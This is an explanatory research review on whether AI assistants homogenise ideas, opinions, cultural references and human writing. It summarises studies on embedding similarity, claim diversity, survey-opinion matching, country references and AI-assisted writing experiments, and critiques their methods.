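To check their results, Wenger and Kenett compared their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person before assistants were common, and found broadly similar variety. They also worried that similar phrasing might make the models look alike, so they repeated the comparison for object uses with one-word answers only. The models' answers were still less varied, at 0.708 against 0.850 for people. But the gap was half as large as before, so phrasing may have accounted for a good part of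 the original gap.

The main limitation is that few people ask an assistant to list uses for a fork. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, a journal version of the work, came out in 2026.

Davey and colleagues' study is closer to everyday use. It drew on 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three answers written by volunteers. Models were more alike than people in both of its comparisons, but the evidence is stronger for the finding that one model's repeated answers are more alike than different people's. That finding held in every language with three embedding models. It also held for a measure that uses no embeddings and counts shared strings of four characters. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but length did not explain the gap, which barely changed when the researchers cut every answer to 500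 characters.

The researchers did fewer checks on the comparison of *different* models with different people. They used only one embedding model and did not repeat the comparison with shortened answers. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, the exception being Basque, where people were more alike.

The gap between one model's answers and people's was also smallest in Basque. Across languages, models tended to give more uniform answers in those they translated better. The smallest models wrote incoherent text in some languages, and the embeddings scored it as diverse, so part of the variety in weaker models isn't real. But the link between better translation and more uniform answers remained when the researchers excluded cases where a model often failed to answer in the right language. If this link holds more widely, assistants' answers in small languages may become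 more uniform as the assistants get better at those languages. However, Basque is the only small language with few resources in the study, and ten of the 13 languages are European.

Answers from different models were less alike than repeated answers from one model, so people who want variety get more of it by asking a second assistant than by asking the same one again.

### Asking for something less obvious

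Jiang and colleagues tested one method for getting more variety from existing models, the min-p setting, and found that most answers stayed very similar. They originally concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one failed method says little about others, especially as people who rated min-p's output in earlier experiments did not find it more diverse. (Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording, and now call methods that work without retraining "an important part of the solution".)

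An alternative is to change the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about…" on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective described the model as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés". This raised the average cosine distance between answers by 30%, from 0.341 to 0.443. The answers were shorter than usual, so the extra variety did not come from padding.

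It is less clear that the answers contained a wider range of ideas. Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in samples of answers to the original request, the poet version, and a version that asked the model to avoid what most models would write. Among answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with either rewording. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the difference was not statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.39).

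This could mean that the rewordings mostly changed the language, but the test was poorly suited to detecting new ideas. It counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers in a sample expressed it. The share of answers that fitted no such idea rose from 20% to around 40%, and some of those answers may have contained ideas that appeared only once or twice, the kind that someone looking for variety would want.

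The rewordings also did little to make the models differ from each other. The average cosine distance between the models' typical answers rose by 4% with one rewording and fell by 3% to 12% with the other four. If everyone used the poet instruction, each assistant would give a wider range of answers, but the assistants would be about as alike as before.

Wenger and Kenett had similar results when they changed the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The strongest version asked for answers as novel and bold as possible and promised a $200 reward. It raised the average distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people.

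A company could add such instructions without any effort from users. But neither study tested whether readers liked the more varied answers as much. Asking for startling images is also different from asking for images that people in a particular place would use. It could lead to everyone getting the same new image, such as a pickpocket instead of the river.

### What embedding scores can detect

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of the scores so far. Eight people judged 90 pairs of answers to requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, with three people rating each pair for similarity in meaning and, separately, in form. Embedding similarity between whole answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings and no significant correlation with the form ratings. A method that uses the same embedding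 model but matches the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61 for meaning, and even a simple count of shared words did better than whole-answer embeddings. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, although people gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

With only 90 pairs, the difference between the methods is uncertain. Jain and colleagues found a much higher correlation (0.78) between embedding distances and people's judgements, possibly because their pairs covered a wider range of tasks. Embeddings are probably better at separating very different answers than at ranking fairly similar ones, and most disputes about assistants concern fairly similar answers.

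Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 models on 25 measures of similarity. For each measure, they calculated

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

where "random" refers to pairs picked from all the answers to all the requests. N is 1 if two models' answers are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. With embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91. The measure of shared words gave 0.34, and the way answers open or close gave about 0.1. The researchers conclude that models say similar things in different words.

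The value for embeddings looks close to complete convergence partly because the comparison is with random pairs, which usually answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised the same weak standard. By the same figures, answers from two different models are about 75% further apart than answers from one model. Both descriptions are accurate, so it makes sense to publish the distances themselves.

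Different measures can show opposite trends. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that the embedding distance between models from different families has fallen over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues also found a fall, of 10%, in 15 open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026. But when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 10%. The models may have converged on general themes while differing more in the specific points they make. On most measures, each model's own answers became more alike over the period.

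An embedding score is therefore reasonable evidence of whether answers cover similar subject matter, but poor evidence of how many ideas they contain. The evidence of similarity is stronger when several embedding models agree and human answers to the same requests are available for comparison. An average similarity of 0.8 could come from one idea paraphrased many times or from a dominant idea and some less common ones, and only reading and labelling the answers can distinguish the two. Labelling requires debatable judgements, such as whether an ocean and a river are the same image, but readers can check the labels against the text.

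When researchers measure cultural diversity, a blunt score can make answers with different ideas look nearly the same, and it can hide real differences between groups of people. In Wu and Piper's study, readers of the same language scored as barely more alike than readers of different languages. National differences in how people interpret stories may be small, or the score may not have detected them. To find out, researchers would need to ask people from the countries concerned which differences between the morals matter to them, and check whether the scores reflect those differences.

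## Facts, viewpoints and cultural references in assistants' answers

When people in several countries ask an assistant about marriage, its answers may vary in the facts they contain, the opinions they favour and the countries they take examples from. Researchers have used "viewpoint diversity" and similar phrases for all three kinds of variation, but each needs its own measure, and an assistant can do well on one and badly on another.

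| What varies | What researchers count | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Distinct statements about a topic, as an effective number | Web pages on the same topic |
| Opinions | The share of answers that choose each option in a survey question | People's answers in national surveys |
| Cultural references | The share of answers that take their example from each country | Countries where the question's language is official |

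### How many claims a reader meets

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counted the claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as marriage and nuclear weapons. Others were people and events from 12 countries, such as the singer Miriam Makeba and the Falklands War. The researchers asked each model about each topic in 200 wordings, once with web pages to draw on and once without, which produced 1.7 million answers.

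Another model split these answers into 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. This is stricter than comparing embeddings. A sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one that denies it have an embedding similarity of 0.94. The rule can also separate claims that a reader would treat as one, such as "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989", because the first doesn't imply the second.

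The score is the effective number based on Shannon's entropy, the version that van Dam prefers:

effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If one group contains 70% of the claims and three others contain 10% each, the effective number is 2.6. The version based on squared shares would give 1.9.

The rare claims in a varied source take more answers to find, so comparing equal numbers of answers would be unfair. The researchers used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate what share of each source they had captured. They then cut the larger samples until that share was the same for all the models.

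They compared the models with the top 40 pages from a Google search for the topic's name. Search is a sensible baseline because it is how many people looked things up before they had assistants, and it comes closer than most baselines to what users would have read otherwise. The pages contained the equivalent of 3,110 equally common claims per topic, on average, and the most diverse model, GPT-5, produced 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than the best model. The true gap is probably larger, because 40 pages captured less of what the web contains than 200 answers captured of what a model would say. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) turns the figure round and puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google, but 2,621 is 15.7% below 3,110.)

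The figures describe what many people who look up the same topic could learn between them. One person would have to read 40 web pages or 200 answers to see all the claims. The figures also count true and false claims alike, so a model that made more mistakes could score higher. The grouping was imperfect too, as about 14% of the leftover claims in a check belonged in an existing group. If the program missed more matches among web pages, whose many authors phrase things differently, part of the gap would come from grouping errors.

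Models scored about 940 on average without access to web pages and about 660 higher with it. The improvement was larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from the other countries, and across countries it correlated with the diversity of the search results (0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which may have hidden many local pages.

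Larger models made less diverse claims. Small models scored about 220 above medium-sized ones, and large models scored about 190 below them. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore repeat the same material, but they did not test this. Errors by small models could also explain part of the difference.

Newer models tended to be more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that each model's own answers became more alike between 2024 and 2026. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. When Wright and colleagues scored the answers in their study by embedding similarity, most of the improvement disappeared, although GPT-5 still stood out. A newer model may give more specific details about the same general themes, which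 would raise the number of claims but leave the embeddings close together. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

### Which proposals disappear

An effective number doesn't show which claims are missing. Peter and colleagues examined this for climate solutions by comparing base models with the assistants made from them. Renewable energy increased the most after post-training. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the smaller base models, so a rate of 10% in a base model would correspond to about 83% in a post-trained one. Political and social approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became rarer.

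The result was similar for poverty and homelessness. After post-training, answers mentioned retraining for workers and universal basic income more often, and reforms to pensions and to how landlords operate less often. The odds of mentioning pension reform fell by a factor of about 27. In both cases, some proposals that would change who holds money or power became rarer, although universal basic income, which became more common, is also a substantial change.

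The wording of the requests may explain some of this. A typical one asked the model to describe, in a sentence, the best concrete solution to the climate crisis. One base model proposed a "social and environmental transformation at a societal level", while its finished version proposed renewable energy and carbon capture. The second answer is narrower but also more concrete, as the request specified. A single sentence has room for only one or two ideas, so the study doesn't show that a longer answer would leave out economics or politics.

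The omissions also change between generations. Four newer low-cost models, including GPT-5-Nano and a version of Claude Haiku, mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the earlier assistants did, but they mentioned alternative economic systems even less. Telling these models to brainstorm before answering brought back some missing topics and pushed out others, such as clean transport. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically on climate questions, stayed closest to the base models. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised models, though the evidence comes from only one model on one subject. They accept that some omissions may be desirable, since base models repeat harmful material as well as neglected ideas.

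### Opinions and national surveys

Researchers can compare assistants' opinions with people's answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about social, political and moral values. Most tests of assistants lack such a human baseline. The survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

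Researchers have put survey questions to models for several years. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, recounts two results from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback leaned left compared with Americans in general and poorly reflected the views of people over 65. Durmus and colleagues found that models' answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Researchers still use the Durmus team's dataset, GlobalOpinionQA. The version in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 28,763 country-question pairs, each with the share of people who chose each option.

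To compare a model with these shares, a researcher needs shares from the model too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports putting questions from the European Social Survey to each model 20 times. Other researchers read the probability that the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to state the percentages itself. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the probabilities show what a model would answer, while the percentages it states form a distribution shaped more like human opinion.

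A close match doesn't necessarily mean that a model reflects a country's outlook. *Speak vs. Know* ranked the 66 countries and regions by how well their opinions matched the percentages given by a version of OLMo. Mongolia came second because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, and any model that spread its percentages evenly would have matched them closely.

A model can also match a country's average opinion without reproducing its disagreements. Suppose survey respondents in a country rate the importance of religion from 1 to 5, and half answer 1 and half answer 5. The average is 3, and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 2. A model that always answers 3 matches the average, but its answers have no spread and no respondent chose 3. A model that divides its answers equally between 2 and 4 also matches the average and keeps half of the spread.

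Ziaei used this ratio of spreads to test eleven models on 10,000 answers from 12 countries. Each model got a short description of each respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general values, and predicted their answer to one of six questions.

| Predictions from | Correct answers | Share of human spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 122% |
| The same model after training on example answers (Tülu 3) | 51.2% | 59% |
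| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 after further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 50% |

Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been correct 52.6% of the time. GPT-4o did no better, even though it was given a good deal of information about each person. Training on example answers halved the spread of the base model's answers but raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. This fits the evidence from one-word answers that this stage of training matters most.

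The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained to predict survey answers, kept between 70% and 87% of the spread in people's answers in Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% in Nigeria. Its predictions for Nigerians were therefore nearly all the same. Because the model was trained for this task, the figure for Nigeria doesn't describe an ordinary assistant.

Some loss of spread is also normal in any prediction, because a forecaster who gives the most likely answer for each person can't predict their individual quirks. If this explained the whole loss, letting the model choose at random according to its own probabilities should restore most of the spread. Ziaei tried this on two of the models trained on survey answers. For the most accurate one, the spread rose only from 50% to 51%. Ziaei did not test the other models this way.

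Studies with different questions have also found that models' answers are reasonable on average but vary too little. *Beyond Averages* (2026), for instance, reports that several models could predict which combinations of brand and promotion shoppers would find more attractive, but the models' answers varied much less than the shoppers' did.

Even a model with the right average and spread on every question might not resemble any real public, because people's opinions don't always fit together neatly. Someone may be strict about religion and relaxed about divorce. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares how answers to different questions go together, and finds that the models' opinions fit together more neatly than people's do. On its scale, the human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, and the models differed from the human populations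 by 1.1 to 2.1.

Another weakness of survey tests is that they measure models in an unusual situation. Most users ask an assistant for advice or an explanation rather than a number from 1 to 5, and the reply may contain several opinions or none. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites earlier findings that models react to changes in wording that make no difference to people, and that their bias varies by topic.

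### Several views in one answer, or different answers for different users

In a hypothetical country, 50% of people think elderly parents should live with their grown children, 30% think it depends on the family, and 20% think they should live apart. One assistant could explain all three views to everyone who asks. Another could argue for a single view in each answer, choosing it at random so that 50% of users hear the first view, 30% the second and 20% the third.

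The second assistant reproduces public opinion exactly and would get full marks on a survey test. But each user hears only one side, can't choose which, and may not learn that the others exist. With the first assistant, every user learns the range of opinion. However, everyone gets the same account of the debate, with the same views included and left out, and a minority view may get as much space as the majority's. If the first assistant had to choose one option in a survey, it might choose the most popular every time and seem to have no diversity at all.

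A researcher therefore needs to count the views in each reply and measure how much replies to different people differ. Dhingra noted that current models do better on the first measure. A good list of views may be enough for a person who wants to understand a dispute, but it does less to preserve differences between communities if they all receive the same list in the same order.

Users can receive different views if they write in different languages. In *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか*, the journalist Furuta (2026) describes a study for the Japan Institute of International Affairs in which nine models answered 15 yes-or-no questions about disputes between China and Japan. The answers matched the Chinese government's position 16.8% of the time in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese. Two Chinese models, Kimi and DeepSeek, exceeded 60% in Chinese. The study did not assess whether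 the answers were correct.

The models' sources also varied with the language, so an answer may reflect whichever government or news organisation publishes most in that language. The differences between answers therefore don't show that the assistants represent what Chinese and Japanese people think. When asked in English whether the Japanese government's view of history signals a return to militarism, the assistants agreed with the Chinese position in 62.2% of answers. Chinese state media were among the most common sources for this question, while only 2.2% of the answers cited a Japanese government website.

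*Clash of Languages* (2026) examines which position models treat as neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The position shifted with the language, but the languages did not have consistent political leanings. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or in the opposite order. A bilingual user might therefore get different opinions in each language without being able to predict which way they would differ.

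### Which countries supply the examples

Early studies of cultural references mostly looked for a bias towards the United States or the English-speaking world. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) asked models in 11 languages for lists of things such as public holidays, and counted how many items belonged to the culture of the language. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) asked models to link statements that are true everywhere to a country, and the models chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya.

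In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested which countries eight models refer to when a question names none. They prepared 1,320 questions on subjects from family values and traditional dances to commodity markets, and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. Each question included an instruction to be brief and choose a place. Another model recorded which countries the answers referred to, and was right 98% of the time in a check of 264 items.

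Most answers referred to a country where the question's language is official. The table shows the share that did, and how many of the others referred to Japan or the United States.

| Model | Language's own countries | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3 Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
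| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan was the most common foreign example for five of the models and the United States for two, with a tie for Gemini. India, China and France followed. Japan featured most heavily in English, where it appeared in about 27% of answers. All the countries where English is an official language, including the United States and India, together made up only 31%.

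The study's title exaggerates a little, though. In the 22 languages where both countries are foreign (all but English and Japanese), Japan and the United States each led in 11. Japan's lead in the totals comes from large languages such as Chinese, Russian and Spanish. By subject, the United States led in geography and economics, and Japan was only third or fourth in politics and history.

In languages with little text online, the models mentioned fewer countries, and these tended to be local. In Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, 83% of answers used a country where the language is official. The number of countries the models mentioned in a language correlated strongly (0.84) with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use for training. Local settings help to keep groups distinct, but when answers include few other countries, speakers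 of small languages learn less about the rest of the world.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. Post-training often increased the number of countries the models referred to but made the references less evenly spread. The largest Llama model in this comparison went from 117 countries to 174, while its evenness score fell from 0.79 to 0.65 out of 1. Evenness fell in seven of the eight comparisons, so counting countries alone would wrongly suggest that post-training usually made the models more diverse. In the OLMo models, most of the change came with training on example answers, as it did for one-word answers.

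### Americanisation

These results don't support a simple account of Americanisation, in which assistants give everyone American examples. An assistant can change the setting of its answers with the language, which an exported film can't do. When these models' answers drew on a foreign country, it was Japan more often than the United States. The same was true of the one-word answers in Parikh's census.

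People may also favour the United States or English more than assistants do. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) describes a task in which people and six models chose a successful country to write about. Asian countries accounted for 47% of people's choices and between 57% and 100% of each model's. North American countries accounted for 21% of people's choices. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people chose English, but no model ever did, and the models tended to choose Portuguese or French instead. The models' answers were also less varied than people's in both cases.

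However, the 43% to 78% of answers with a "local" setting may include many that are not local to the person who asks. A Mexican who asks in Spanish and gets an example from Spain would count as having received a local answer, and so would an Indian who asks in English and gets one from Texas. To separate language from country, researchers need several countries for each language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this for survey opinions, with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish. The study of country references also forced the models to choose a place. In ordinary use, an assistant might give a general answer or ask where the user lives.

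An answer can show American influence without using an American example. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that when the request didn't specify a currency, models gave 80% of financial figures in US dollars and 17% in the local currency. For distances in Germany, Japan, Russia and China, they always used metric units. So the models followed local custom for distance but mostly an American default for money, although the dollar is also the usual currency for international comparisons.

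Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about people and events from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English articles more than the local ones, and they did not clearly reflect the local articles more for any country. An answer about South Korea's Gwangju uprising can therefore leave out much of what Koreans have written about it. But the questions were all in English, which would tend to favour English sources, and the same models might draw on different material if asked in Korean.

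## Whether people's own writing becomes more alike

People who use assistants could come to write more alike by publishing what an assistant wrote, letting it edit their drafts, or picking up its habits and keeping them when they write without it. Most of the evidence is about publishing and editing. Changed habits would matter most for culture, because they would last even if people stopped using assistants.

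### Measuring style

Researchers who study style look for features that depend little on a text's topic. One is sentence complexity, which they often measure by the average distance between grammatically linked words. For example, the subject is next to its verb in "The dog barked" but five words away from it in "The dog that bit the postman barked".

Function words, such as "we", "the" and "although", serve a grammatical purpose and appear in texts on any subject. People choose them mostly without thinking, so they can reveal something about the writer. Researchers can also count recurring sentence patterns, such as "It's not just a meal, it's a memory", by comparing the grammatical structure of sentences rather than their words.

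Researchers can also test how well a program predicts an author's traits from a text. They train it on texts by people whose age, politics or personality they know, then give it texts by other people. If its predictions are better than chance, the texts contain markers of those traits. If the predictions get worse after an assistant edits the texts, the markers have become weaker or harder to recognise.

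For homogenisation, the spread of scores matters more than their level. Suppose three writers score 2, 5 and 8 for complexity. The average is 5, and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 6. If an assistant edits their work and the scores become 5, 6 and 7, the average rises to 6 but the variance falls to about 0.7, so the texts are more complex on average but also much more alike in complexity.

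### Before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, is the largest study of this kind. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven collections. Nearly 780,000 of them come from three collections that the researchers followed from January 2018: stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, articles from the American local news site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The Patch series ends in November 2023 and the others end a year later.

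The researchers scored each text on five features and calculated how much the scores varied each month. One feature was the grammatical distance described above. The other four were measures of vocabulary, including the type-token ratio and the number of words that occur only once, so "writing complexity" in this study mostly means vocabulary richness. The researchers estimated the trend before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, any sudden change at the release, and any change in the trend afterwards.

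| Texts | Trend in variance before | Sudden change at release | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Falling |
| Abstracts | Falling | No clear change | Falling faster |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp fall | Falling (barely significant) |

Variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, but the sudden drop described in the paper's discussion is statistically significant only for Patch. It is hard to attribute that drop to ChatGPT, because few local reporters could have changed how they worked within weeks. Something else may have changed at Patch around the same time.

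Sourati and colleagues also estimated the share of texts written by AI, using a detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models. If AI use causes the convergence, a rise in this share should help to predict a later fall in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month, which meant estimating 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The test for the abstracts used only the previous five months and had more data, but their variance was already falling before ChatGPT existed.

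Even a convincing time series would show only that the texts on a site had become more alike. If some people paste in stories that an assistant wrote, the variance can fall while everyone else writes as before. A change in who contributes could also lower it. Some of the vocabulary measures depend on text length, so the variance could also fall because texts became more similar in length.

### Rewriting the same texts

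To isolate the effect of an assistant, Sourati and colleagues had three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The prompts made neutral requests, such as rephrasing the text or correcting its grammar. The study's best-known result, a fall of 21% to 50% in the variance of writing complexity, comes from this test and not from the time series. It therefore describes the effect of having a model rewrite texts, not how much variety writing on the internet has lost.

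The range also leaves out some weaker results. For the two main requests, variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, request and collection, by 18% to 51% according to the published figures. It fell by a non-significant 16% in another and rose by 23% in the last, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

The content of the texts mostly stayed the same. In 87% of cases, the embedding similarity between the original and the rewritten version was above 0.95. Embedding scores are a rough measure of meaning, but four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and found almost no differences in information.

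Rewriting weakened the signs of who had written a text. The researchers tested this on four more collections: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays, Facebook posts by 2,691 people, and reactions to news articles by 57 people. They trained programs to guess the writers' traits from the original texts, then applied the same programs to the rewritten ones. The table shows the programs' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect.

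| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as an average loss of six percentage points. The programs were not very good to begin with, so for most traits they lost between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing.

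After rewriting, the programs also erred systematically, more often classifying authors as older, male, Democratic, less empathetic and more concerned with morality. The results for age, gender and party come entirely from congressional speeches, some of them from the nineteenth century, so they may not apply to ordinary emails. The programs were also trained only on unedited text. A program trained on edited text, or a person used to reading it, might find other clues to the author.

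Sourati and colleagues also report that some individual markers disappeared after rewriting while others survived. For example, extraverts used more pronouns in the original essays, but this link was no longer statistically significant in the rewritten ones. However, the correlation was already weak and barely changed, falling from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between gender and words for negative emotions weakened much more, to about a third of its original size. The link between neuroticism and such words stayed about as strong (0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after).

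Losing these markers has benefits as well as costs. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* points out that a standard style can protect writers from prejudice against non-standard dialects and make it harder to profile people by their language. But if an assistant fills in missing words, doctors may miss early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as sentences without articles or auxiliary verbs.

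### When the writer has the final say

In everyday use, people can reject the model's version of their text, which nobody in the rewriting test could do. If they restored their own phrases, much of the convergence might disappear.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with 1,501 people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, a list of their reasons, or only a 0-to-100 rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. When asked to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, people changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of these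 they said it expressed their opinion better.

About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI help and rated them on 29 attributes, such as how confident or angry the writer seemed. On 22 of the 29, the AI-assisted paragraphs were significantly more alike than the ones people had written alone. Much of this was because AI help raised the lowest scores. With AI help, writers who had seemed unusually unconfident gained about 18 points out of 100 for confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3.

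With AI help, writers also seemed better educated and more likely to be native speakers of English. A person who faces prejudice because of their English may welcome this, but the AI help removes a sign of where they come from.

In a second experiment, with 669 writers, a warning made no clear difference. Some people saw a notice that AI tends to change how a writer comes across, for instance by making their politics seem more extreme. They edited the text and preferred the AI version about as often as people who saw no notice.

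This is stronger evidence of uptake than the rewriting test, because people approved the text as a statement of their own views. But everyone in the experiment lived in the United Kingdom and wrote in English, so the experiment shows convergence only within one country.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran the most direct test of whether assistants make cultures more alike, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

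The researchers assigned people at random to write alone (24 Indians and 29 Americans) or with suggestions from GPT-4o (36 Indians and 29 Americans). When a writer paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, and the writer could accept them by pressing a key or keep typing. The model received the topic and the text typed so far, but not which country the writer was in. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

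On average, 53% of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42% in the Americans' came from the model's suggestions. With suggestions, similarity increased among texts from the same country, and it increased more between Indian and American texts. The average embedding similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

The change was also larger for Indians. Texts they wrote with suggestions moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to what Americans wrote alone, while texts Americans wrote with suggestions moved 0.12 closer to what Indians wrote alone.

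Similarity scores can rise because everyone uses the same stock phrases, so a better test of between-group diversity is whether the two groups can still be told apart. Agarwal and colleagues trained one program to guess the writer's country from texts written alone, and it was right 90.6% of the time. A second program, trained on texts written with AI suggestions, was right 83.5% of the time. Because the second program learned from AI-assisted texts, unfamiliarity with them can't explain its lower score, though it might explain the lower score in Sourati and colleagues' test. When only the emails were counted, accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the emails written with suggestions retained little sign of the writers' nationality.

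A drop in grammatical errors doesn't seem to explain the result, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. Some of the change was in content. One Indian participant who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about sweets, gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", but still mentioned lamps and fireworks. There was less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, while none without suggestions did, but the share who chose Christmas was nearly the same, at 14% and 12.5%.

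The experiment was small, and its statistics overstate how certain the results are. The comparison between countries for texts written without AI rests on 2,784 pairs of texts, but only 53 people wrote them, and the test treated every pair as independent. The experiment also used only one model, from 2024, which wasn't told where the writer was from. An assistant told that a user lives in Chennai might suggest a local festival, but people who use suggestions inside an email program usually can't give the model that information.

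The result therefore shows that writing with suggestions can reduce the differences between texts by people from two cultures. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask anyone to write again without suggestions, so nobody knows whether the Indian participants' own style changed.

### From words to opinions

Experiments on opinions give better evidence of a change in people themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the views participants gave in a survey afterwards.

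The effect may last. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, an article by the journalist Liu Xia (2026) based on a report in Nature, describes biased suggestions that still influenced people's views weeks later on subjects including the death penalty.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), which examined how people write with an assistant moment by moment, offers a plausible explanation. Writers began to evaluate and develop the ideas the assistant suggested instead of searching their memories for their own. A person who works this way can reject a bad suggestion and still never think of the point they would have made alone.

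These experiments show that an assistant can change opinions, but opinions would converge only if most people used assistants that lean the same way. The researchers also chose a strong bias, and ordinary assistants may be less biased or present several views.

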